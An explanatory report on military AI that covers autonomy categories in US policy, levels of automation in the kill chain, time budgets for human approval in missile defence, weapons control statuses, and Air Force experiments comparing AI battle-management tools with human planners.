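# Control, supervision and capability in military AI systems

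## What has to be decided when AI enters a weapon or command system

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work people used to do in weapons and headquarters, such as recognising a vehicle in a video picture, ranking a list of targets or steering a munition over its last kilometre. Some of it is decades old. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote US policy on the subject, says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and fires at them.

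According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Most depend on a radio link to a pilot, which the enemy can jam, so software that can complete a mission without the link is very valuable. Armed forces that want this software must decide how much of the work to hand over to it, how people will supervise it, and how reliable it must be before its speed or skill justifies using it.

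### The kill chain

The kill chain is the soldiers' term for the sequence from finding a target to checking the result of the strike. For example, a reconnaissance drone films a wood a few kilometres behind the front, where a tank is parked under the trees. Someone notices a shape in the footage and establishes that it is an enemy tank, not a tractor or a friendly vehicle. Someone works out which unit has a weapon within reach and recommends a strike. A commander decides whether the strike is lawful and worth making. A pilot flies an armed drone into the tank, and a second look at the tank shows whether another drone is needed. CSIS counts three to six people for one such attack, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and the commander who decides whether to strike.

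Software can enter at every step. An image classifier, a program trained on many pictures of a type of object, can find and identify the tank. Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield management system, merges drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and civilian reports into a shared picture. Software of this type can also assign tasks, in effect recommending who should strike what. Guidance software can fly the last stretch. A small technical change may be enough to remove the human decision, because the classifier's output can go straight to the flight controls instead of to an officer's screen.

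### Capability, reliability, robustness, control and supervision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, orders US national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure it is dependable. It defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance when circumstances vary, even beyond the conditions the designers expected. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results, and can correct it when they need to.

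The memorandum does not define capability, which ordinarily means what a system can do at its best, including its speed, range of tasks and accuracy. It also combines control and supervision under controllability, though they are easier to understand separately. Control is the power to decide what a system does and to stop or correct it in time. Supervision is the work of watching the system, judging its output and stepping in. Control depends on supervision, because a stop button works only if someone informed and quick enough is there to press it.

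A weapon can have some of these properties without the others. Horowitz describes a type of radar-homing missile that dates from the 1980s. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. The missile is fast and may be highly reliable, but nobody can call it back. Even if the radar is on the roof of a school, the missile will work as required and destroy it.

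Suppose an officer at headquarters monitors a targeting program all day and can reject any building on its ranked list of forty. The program gives no reasons for its ranking, and the officer has no other information about the buildings. The officer is therefore approving every strike without any basis for refusing one. US policy tries to prevent this by requiring weapon interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

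An AI weapon may also lack the robustness to cope with its surroundings. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to The Insider, which relied on reporting by The New York Times, its software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached any because it failed to get round a building beside the station.

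### Loops and categories

Public debate sorts weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of selecting a target and engaging it. A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop watches the weapon and can veto its actions. When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation.

US policy uses different terms and rests on Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive; the definitions here are from the 2023 text. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two vocabularies roughly as follows.

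| US category | Who selects the target | What an operator can do once the weapon is active | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Depends on the weapon; with a fire-and-forget missile, nothing | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end the engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing, in the pure case | Out of the loop |

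The match is loose enough to have misled people inside the Pentagon. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, although the colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons had publicly claimed in 2021 that a person must authorise every engagement. The actual standard is that every weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service explains, that judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it does not require anyone to steer it. (Many states and campaigners want the law to demand more, under the name of meaningful human control.)

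Operator-supervised weapons also count as autonomous, because the weapon still selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, track and identify targets, alert the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator chooses the target.

Choosing a "specific target group" means choosing a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft; a model of tank is too general. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the directive does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander chose.

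### Four weapons put to the test

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the easiest to classify. It is a drone that circles over an area and dives on a target when it finds one. In the brochure *HARPY* (2025), its maker, IAI, advertises it as "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. In its autonomous mode it can circle for up to nine hours, comparing the radio emissions it picks up with a stored library of radar signals. This does not require machine learning. IAI also notes that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. That makes it autonomous under US definitions, because the operator chooses a class of object and a region, and the weapon selects the individual radar. The missile in Horowitz's account homes on the same sort of signal but is semi-autonomous, because the pilot had a particular radar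 in mind. A bystander watching either weapon in flight could not tell which category it belonged to.

IAI later built a smaller related weapon, the Mini Harpy. Janes, the defence publisher, quotes the company as saying it designed the weapon so that operators can call off the attack at any stage.

The Altius, a family of drones from the US company Anduril, is harder to classify because its capabilities and its use suggest different categories. Just Security describes drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks under one operator. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, when an Altius identifies a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous. A change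 in procedure, or perhaps in a setting, could quickly move it into another category. To guard against this, US policy treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous for approval purposes.

Whether Russia's V2U drone counts as autonomous depends on evidence about how it is flown as well as on how autonomy is defined. The Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes findings by Ukrainian military intelligence that the drone can search for and select targets by itself, using a commercially available Nvidia module. The same drone could also take orders from a pilot, who saw through its camera over a mobile-phone network; investigators found a Ukrainian SIM card inside. When flown that way, it is not autonomous. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that V2Us from late 2025 carried no external communications hardware, which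 makes control by a pilot less likely.

A missing antenna proves that nobody could intervene, but not that the software chose the target, since a drone flying to programmed coordinates needs no antenna either. In June 2026, tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry who has examined recovered V2Us, described autonomous target selection as still in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that no one has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. The safest reading is that Russia has built and used a weapon in the autonomous category, but that how often it selects its own targets remains uncertain.

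In the last case, from November 2025, a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank after losing its communications link. McAuliffe writes that a person had picked the tank and the software guided only the final attack. In the International Business Times article *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, a spokeswoman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, said that in general the operator locks onto the target and the AI then takes over, which makes jamming useless. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, usually counted as having a human in the loop. But nobody can stop it once the link fails, whereas the crew of a Phalanx can switch off the gun even though it picks its own targets. The US categories are based on who selected the target, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone can still stop the attack.

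A small change in instructions would also make that Ukrainian drone autonomous. The operator could keep the same camera, chip and warhead but send the drone to an area and leave it to search there for any tank in its library. The Zaporizhzhia strike is a borderline case. The Insider reports that operators sent the drone to a specific gas station and the software chose the point of impact, which is close to ordinary terminal guidance. The International Business Times reports that they sent it to the general vicinity, where it selected its own target. The two accounts describe the same wreckage but support different classifications because they differ on what the operators intended.

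Command software is also hard to fit into this scheme. A program that merges sensor feeds and proposes targets to a staff is not a weapon system under the directive, even when its proposals shape every strike. CSIS wants to extend the definition to any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them without a person intervening. That would close a real gap, but it would still exclude a program that makes suggestions to a tired officer who accepts all of them.

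### The costs of waiting and the costs of error

There is a serious case for moving faster. Ukrainian pilots have reportedly lost thousands of drones a month to Russian jamming, and each lost drone may leave a target alive that later kills someone. Pulling people back from the front also saves lives. When a US F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while others deliberate. Horowitz adds that commanders have strong reasons to reject unreliable weapons, since their lives depend on them. The directive itself accepts some risk, because it treats minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, rather than never firing.

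Evidence from the same battlefield also supports caution. Beskrestnov reports that seven V2Us attacked a village in the Kharkiv region in May 2025, when vehicles had gathered near a parcel depot and people were at a market. If the drones did choose those targets, according to the Long War Journal, either the software could not tell civilian from military objects or its programmers had set it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets. Better recognition would help only with the first problem. These drones are valuable because they work without a radio link that can be jammed, but without that link an operator cannot veto or correct an attack.

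Some people who urge caution do not object to such weapons in principle. During a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he objected that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. That claim concerns a particular technology at a particular time, and testing can provide evidence for or against it. It has little bearing on the Harpy, which uses no such model.

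The Pentagon's targeting manual, revised in April 2026, anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A commander could follow it and still not know how much to delegate to AI.

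Planners first have to divide the kill chain between people and software, because that division determines what the software must be good at. They can then compare its performance with that of the people it would replace, and test whether the result holds up under jamming, deception and bad weather. Supervisors have to catch the failures that testing has not ruled out, so planners next have to design the supervisors' work and account for the known ways human supervisors fail, both in cockpits and in targeting staffs. These questions have to be answered before anyone can usefully argue about whether a machine that outperforms people still needs a person in control, and who should have the authority to approve, limit or forbid its use.

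## Dividing the work between people and machines

Anyone who automates part of the kill chain has to choose which functions to give to software and how much control people keep over each. The usual starting point is a scale that two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the 1970s for underwater robots.

### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined the remote control of vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects with mechanical arms. An operator can steer every movement of the arm or tell the computer to fetch an object and leave the details to it. Sheridan and Verplank sorted the possible arrangements into ten levels. Researchers now usually quote a version from 2000, which runs roughly as follows.

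| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Recommends an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action, waits a fixed time, then carries it out | Can veto it during the wait |
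| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

For weapons, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because a level 6 weapon shoots even if the operator is distracted or dead, while a level 5 weapon holds its fire. A human in the loop corresponds to level 5 or below, and a human on the loop to roughly level 6. At level 7, the crew learns of a shot only after it has been fired, though they may still be able to stop the next one.

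### Rating four functions separately

A single number poorly describes a system that automates some tasks but not others. In 2000 Sheridan and two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer picks a level of automation for each, then considers how those choices affect people's workload and grasp of the situation, and whether people may become complacent or lose skills through disuse. The designer next considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

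The table applies the model to two cases. One is the Phalanx, the warship gun, which has manual and automatic modes. The other is an imaginary strike-planning cell, a staff that picks the next day's targets.

| Function | Phalanx, manual mode | Phalanx, automatic mode | Strike-planning cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the radar searches and tracks | High: the same | High: software merges drone video, satellite images and reports |
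| Analysing it | High: the computer evaluates the threat | High: the same | Fairly high: software labels and ranks objects, and analysts check some of them |
| Choosing an action | Level 4: the computer recommends firing | Level 7 or above: the computer chooses | Level 3 or 4: software proposes, and officers choose |
| Carrying it out | Partly automated: the operator fires, and the gun aims itself | High: the gun fires and checks for a kill | Low: people issue the orders |

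Switching the Phalanx to automatic changes only the last two functions. The crew already relied on the computer to identify threats.

The planning cell looks safer because people choose every target and have hours to do it, but that depends on the second row. Suppose the software examines 4,000 vehicles in drone footage and displays 40. The officers can discuss each of the 40, but nobody looks at the other 3,960. If the software has labelled a school bus as a troop carrier, the officers will see it listed as a troop carrier. They can correct the label only by going back to the footage, which means redoing some of the automated work. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a US Air Force exercise with a similar division of labour, which paired people with AI in an "accelerated kill chain" to measure how far the software could support human decisions without replacing them.

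Some experimental evidence supports leaving the last step to a person. In one condition of the experiment described in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. The researchers concluded that performance alone was reason enough for pilots to keep control of weapon release. However, responding quickly is only part of supervision, because an alert pilot can still believe the computer when it misidentifies a target.

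### Objections to the scales

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the Pentagon to give up on levels of autonomy. It called them "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The armed services had spent time and money on roadmaps for moving vehicles from one level to the next, but no single level describes a whole mission. A drone may take off and navigate by itself while an analyst interprets its video and a pilot approves any shot, and the division of work changes again when the drone loses its link and flies home. Designers who overlooked this left gaps that the services had to fill with extra people.

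The task force blamed a misreading of Sheridan's levels of automation, which he had offered as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. The task force wanted designers to assign each mental task to a person or a computer, phase by phase and at each level of command, and to state openly the trade-offs in each choice.

This is a strong objection to rating an entire weapon from one to ten. It is weaker against the four-function model, and planners can answer most of it by filling in a new table for each phase of the mission. Naming the functions also clears up a confusion that DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds in how people talk about loops. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance.

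Researchers also disagree about whether the ratings predict anything. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people performed better and had less to do while it worked, but they performed worse when it failed and had a weaker grasp of the situation. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

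Few of those studies involved professionals doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether designers should rely on the model at all. They then tested it on expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that the lumberjack pattern did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment never tested what happens when the automation itself fails, because the simulated fault was in a plant valve and the software guiding the operators kept working. The operators' own ratings also fitted the lumberjack pattern. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

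Sheridan, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, came to think that dividing the work would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". An air-defence crew should still plan as though the lumberjack effect were real, because if the software mislabels an aircraft they have not been following, they may have only seconds to notice.

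### A time budget for missile defence

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in about 83 seconds. If the system needs 30 seconds to establish a track, work out where to aim and get an interceptor to the missile, the crew has 53 seconds left, which is enough to check one track, try the radio and consult the captain. If five missiles are due to arrive together and one officer must approve each shot, the officer has under 11 seconds for each.

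In general, with detection at distance *D*, a missile speed of *v*, a system time of *s* and *n* missiles arriving together:

time per decision = (*D*/*v* − *s*) / *n*

If each approval takes *h* seconds, the officer can approve every shot only when *D* is at least *v*(*s* + *nh*). With ten seconds per approval, the radar must detect the five missiles at least 24 kilometres away, so the ship in the example has one kilometre to spare. The next table uses ten seconds for approving a shot and four for spotting and vetoing a mistake. Both figures are guesses that a navy would have to replace with measurements of its own crews.

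| Detection distance | Missile speed | Time to arrival | Left for the crew | Per missile, salvo of five | Feasible human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | 53 s | 10.7 s | Approve each shot, barely |
| 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 s | 37 s | 7.3 s | Veto |
| 15 km | 300 m/s | 50 s | 20 s | 4.0 s | Veto, barely |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 s | 3 s | 0.7 s | Set limits beforehand |
| 25 km | 600 m/s | 42 s | 12 s | 2.3 s | Set limits beforehand |

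At nine kilometres the crew's share of the time reaches zero, even against a single missile.

Crews can gain time by splitting the salvo between two officers. One officer can also approve all five shots at once, but then nobody would separately check a friendly aircraft mixed in with the missiles. A veto is quicker than approval because the officer can skip the obvious threats and study the track that seems odd, but an overloaded officer who does nothing has in effect agreed to fire. If the missiles arrive ten seconds apart, the officer has almost 19 seconds for each, so a competent attacker will try to make them arrive together.

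US officials have drawn the same conclusion about speed. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, telling the Senate in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said of keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore".

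The Phalanx reached that point decades ago. According to *Last line of defense*, a description by its manufacturer, RTX, the gun fires at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. In RTX's example, a missile two kilometres away is less than seven seconds from the hull. On newer versions, operators can look at a target through a camera before engaging it, which is useful against a slow boat or a helicopter. A person still decides to switch the gun to automatic when the crew can no longer keep up, but that decision covers everything that meets the gun's criteria until someone switches it back.

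Mistakes at that speed are hard to catch. According to the National Security Journal, a Phalanx once mistakenly locked onto a friendly American jet and fired on it. Crews of the larger Patriot and Aegis systems have also misidentified aircraft, with fatal results. A land-based version of the Phalanx defends against rockets and mortar shells, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship and weapons command. The problem may be worse there because friendly helicopters may be using the same airspace.

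The most dependable way to protect friendly aircraft is to keep them out of range while the gun is on automatic. Air bases have a procedure for this, and pilots who follow it are safer than those who rely on a gunner to react in time. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes a base defense zone, which extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can shoot and has set rules for how aircraft enter, leave and identify themselves.

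### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence commanders also set one of three weapons control statuses in advance to determine how readily their units may fire. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, it may fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

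The difference shows in how units treat an aircraft that gives no identification signal and is attacking nobody. A unit on hold leaves it alone unless ordered to shoot. A unit on tight also leaves it alone, because nobody has established that it is hostile. A unit on free may shoot it down because it has not been identified as friendly. According to the U.S. Air Force, senior air-defence commanders can delegate the authority to set the status, and the right of self-defence applies whatever the status.

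Will Thibeau, who directs the American Military Project at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wants to extend this system to autonomous weapons. In Blaze Media (2026), he argues that the responsible commander should set a status for every such weapon, based on how hard it is to tell targets from everything else. He would allow tight or free against warships in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic. In downtown Tehran, he would require hold, with a person authorising each engagement.

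This approach has considerable advantages. Commanders already know the vocabulary. They would set the status while they still had time to think, and the time budget shows that they may not have time later. It would also be clear who was responsible for the decision. Thibeau argues that a commander who sets a machine's status to "weapons free" is responsible for the results, exactly as with a battery of human gunners, and that without a doctrine operators and engineers will have to improvise.

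But the statuses rely on human abilities that software may lack. When a crew positively identifies an aircraft, it weighs radar, radio calls, flight plans and its own doubts. A program typically compares a score with a threshold, and "weapons tight" does not specify whether that threshold should be 80 percent or 99.9. Soldiers on hold may also fire in self-defence, whereas Thibeau's version of hold requires a person to authorise every shot by the machine. If that is the rule, doctrine has to state it, because a programmer who copied the existing definition would include the self-defence exception.

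### Limits on area, time and target type

A status governs how sure a unit must be before it fires. Commanders can also restrict where a weapon operates, for how long and against which targets. Thibeau points out that the Pentagon's directive already requires designs that confine engagements to a time frame and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that such limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention. The operator at the end of the process may be tired, overloaded or slower than the machine, while the commander who sets the limits can consult lawyers, maps and test results.

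Other things being equal, a weapon has more chances to meet something its designers did not expect when it searches a larger area or searches for longer. A weapon that searches a two-kilometre by two-kilometre square for half an hour covers two square-kilometre-hours. One that searches a ten-kilometre by ten-kilometre square for nine hours, the advertised endurance of the Harpy, covers 900, so it has about 450 times as many such chances. A time limit also prevents harm from outdated information, since a road that held only army trucks at noon may be full of refugees by two.

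Limits on target type depend on the sensor. Few civilian objects give off the signals of an air-defence radar, so a weapon that attacks only those signals can distinguish its targets from civilian objects more easily than one that attacks vehicles. Horowitz told the podcaster Jordan Schneider about a loitering munition with software trained on a narrow set of images, such as Russian tanks. The munition checks one object after another until it finds a match. "Russian tanks" is a much narrower category than "military vehicles", which could include a pickup truck.

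*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that armed forces should give up trying to control military AI systems closely and should instead extend mission command to them. Under mission command, a superior sets the aim and the constraints and leaves the method to subordinates. In the paper's view, "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and micromanaging officers. It notes that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The comparison with mission command is helpful for planning, but mission command works because subordinates understand more than the order contains. A lieutenant who finds a school inside the assigned area will stop and call headquarters even if nobody mentioned schools, whereas a weapon will stop only if its software can recognise the school and someone has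 programmed it to stop there. The paper itself rates several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines.

### Where civilians and fighters mix

Suppose a classifier recognises 95 percent of the military targets it sees and mistakes 1 percent of civilian objects for them. In a stretch of sea with 40 warships and 10 merchant ships, it would pick out 38 warships and probably leave every merchant ship alone. In a city district with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out nine or ten tanks and about 20 civilian vehicles. Thibeau is therefore right that the setting should determine the status. Weapons free would be even worse in the city, because almost nobody there can be positively identified as friendly.

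Requiring hold in cities has a drawback that Thibeau does not discuss. A person can authorise each engagement only while the radio link works, and these drones were built mainly because links fail. Under hold, a drone that loses its link while searching has to leave or crash harmlessly. It could still finish an attack on a target that a person had already picked, as the Ukrainian drone did with the Russian tank. This restriction seems reasonable in a city, though a commander whose troops are under fire there may disagree.

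The hardest places to classify fall between the open sea and a capital city, such as the Kharkiv village whose market Russian V2U drones attacked. A commander looking at a map might assume that a village so close to the front had been evacuated, and set weapons tight. The commander could reduce the danger by sending a reconnaissance drone first, limiting the weapons to ten minutes over one road and restricting them to tanks. But if enemy fighters drive pickups and wear civilian clothes, no restriction on target type will separate them from shoppers, because they differ in what they are doing. Hold is then the only one of the three statuses that fits.

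Where the enemy does use tanks, the choice between hold and tight depends largely on the 1 percent figure. A commander would need to know whether it is accurate for this village and this camera, and whether a tired analyst looking at the same pictures would make fewer mistakes.

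## Comparing the machine's performance with people's

A commander could compare software with a tired analyst by giving both the same drone footage of a village and counting their errors. The comparison is fair only if both do the same task with the same information, time limit and conditions. If the analyst also has last night's radio intercepts, or an engineer has cleaned up the footage for the software, the better score may reflect the extra help.

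The commander needs to know how many tanks the machine and the people each missed, and how many other objects each mistook for tanks. Either number is easy to reduce if the other is allowed to rise. For example, a classifier that labels every vehicle a tank will never miss one, but it will mistake every other vehicle for a tank.

Suitable people for such tests are hard to find. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a trial with only four image analysts from the Brazilian air force. The paper calls it a pilot evaluation and explains that very few analysts have the necessary courses and experience. In a group of four, one unusually sharp or distracted analyst can shift the human average by many points.

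Commanders usually want to know how much better people do with the software than without it, because they rarely have to choose between software alone and people alone. Measuring that improvement requires a separate trial.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat and assign them tasks. For each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build AI tools for one step of that work.

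*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official article, describes the first round, held in April. Crews had to work out which actions, from striking a given object to rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian crews first played a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge called its errors "on par with human error". Because the crews played without the software first, some of their improvement may have come from practice. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the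 software.

In the second round, in July, the software had to rank the weapons available for destroying a given target. Six companies and a team of military programmers took part. Officials gave differing accounts of the results in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense), *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (DefenseScoop) and *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025).

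| Account | Speed and quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War article | Recommendations in under ten seconds; 30 times as many options as people alone | Accuracy on par with people's |
| Col. John Ohlund, who directed the project, in DefenseScoop | Recommendations 16 times faster; 30 times as many solutions | Error rates similar to people's |
| Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the project team, in Breaking Defense | Ten plans in about eight seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Plans not necessarily "completely viable" |

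By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster than people at producing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan, far above Ohlund's figure of 16 times. The two officers may have been timing different things. Their accounts of the plans' quality are compatible, since people's plans also contain errors, but the official article would leave a reader more confident than Claude was.

The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, which would look fine to anyone who had not checked the forecast. He concluded that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to check the plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded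 the host squadron, attributed some wrong answers to the Air Force's failure to supply weather data. A person would have considered the weather automatically. The test was unfair in that respect, because the software had less information. But wartime data will have gaps too, and an experienced officer may notice that something is missing.

The number of plans makes errors harder to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to Ohlund, about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single fix would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of every 300 solutions would be faulty. The tools ranked their solutions, so the number of faulty ones among the top few matters most to a busy crew, but none of the three accounts gives that number.

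### The 97 percent result

In the third round, in September, the tools had to build whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support it would need. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software did this in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which are confident but false outputs.

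He described the human planners in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. American, Canadian and British personnel, most of them trained in air operations, had one hour to solve problems that also involved other services' specialities. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment deliberately put them under stress, and they used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

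People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could process them. The people had to rely on memory and often could not recall what they had read.

The headline also compares the best tool with typical people. The winner is usually lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its quality. If seven tools were each right 85 percent of the time in the long run and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93 percent. The Air Force article gives no scores for the other tools, though one participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions".

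It is also unclear how the Air Force judged viability. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the judges, defines the standard or gives the number of plans. If the judges knew which plans came from software, their hopes or doubts about the software could have affected the scores. This round also did not resolve the earlier problem with weather. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff manually announced events such as airfield closures.

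Still, luck and lenient judging are unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, and the people's handicaps were realistic, since crews in a major war would also be hurried and short of experience with the problems they faced. The experiment is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat an overloaded crew at combining a lot of new information quickly, but weaker evidence about an experienced staff with its own specialists and familiar data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme.

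Checking the machine's plans takes up some of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, one machine-made plan takes about three minutes in all, compared with 19 for the people. Generating and checking ten would take more than 20 minutes.

The Air Force continued the series in 2026. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain who took part in May recalled that a week earlier, one task had taken 50 minutes to an hour. With the software, the captain's team finished five or six in that time, though the team had also gained a week's practice. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the participants also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is good for improving a tool but does not produce an independent score. Another round followed in July,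 with software that tracked how crews worked with and without the tools. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no accuracy figures.

### Maven's recognition accuracy

A planning tool starts from targets that someone has already identified. Project Maven was originally meant to identify them. GZERO Media (2026) describes it as a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by analyzing drone footage. The best-known figures for its accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent.

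Military Times does not define accuracy. The percentages could be the share of real targets that each side found or the share of its identifications that were right. It is also unclear whether the analysts saw the same images for the same length of time, or how much worse they did in bad weather. The analysts would still be well ahead of the software if snow cut their score to 50 percent, but they would have almost no advantage if it cut their score to 30 percent.

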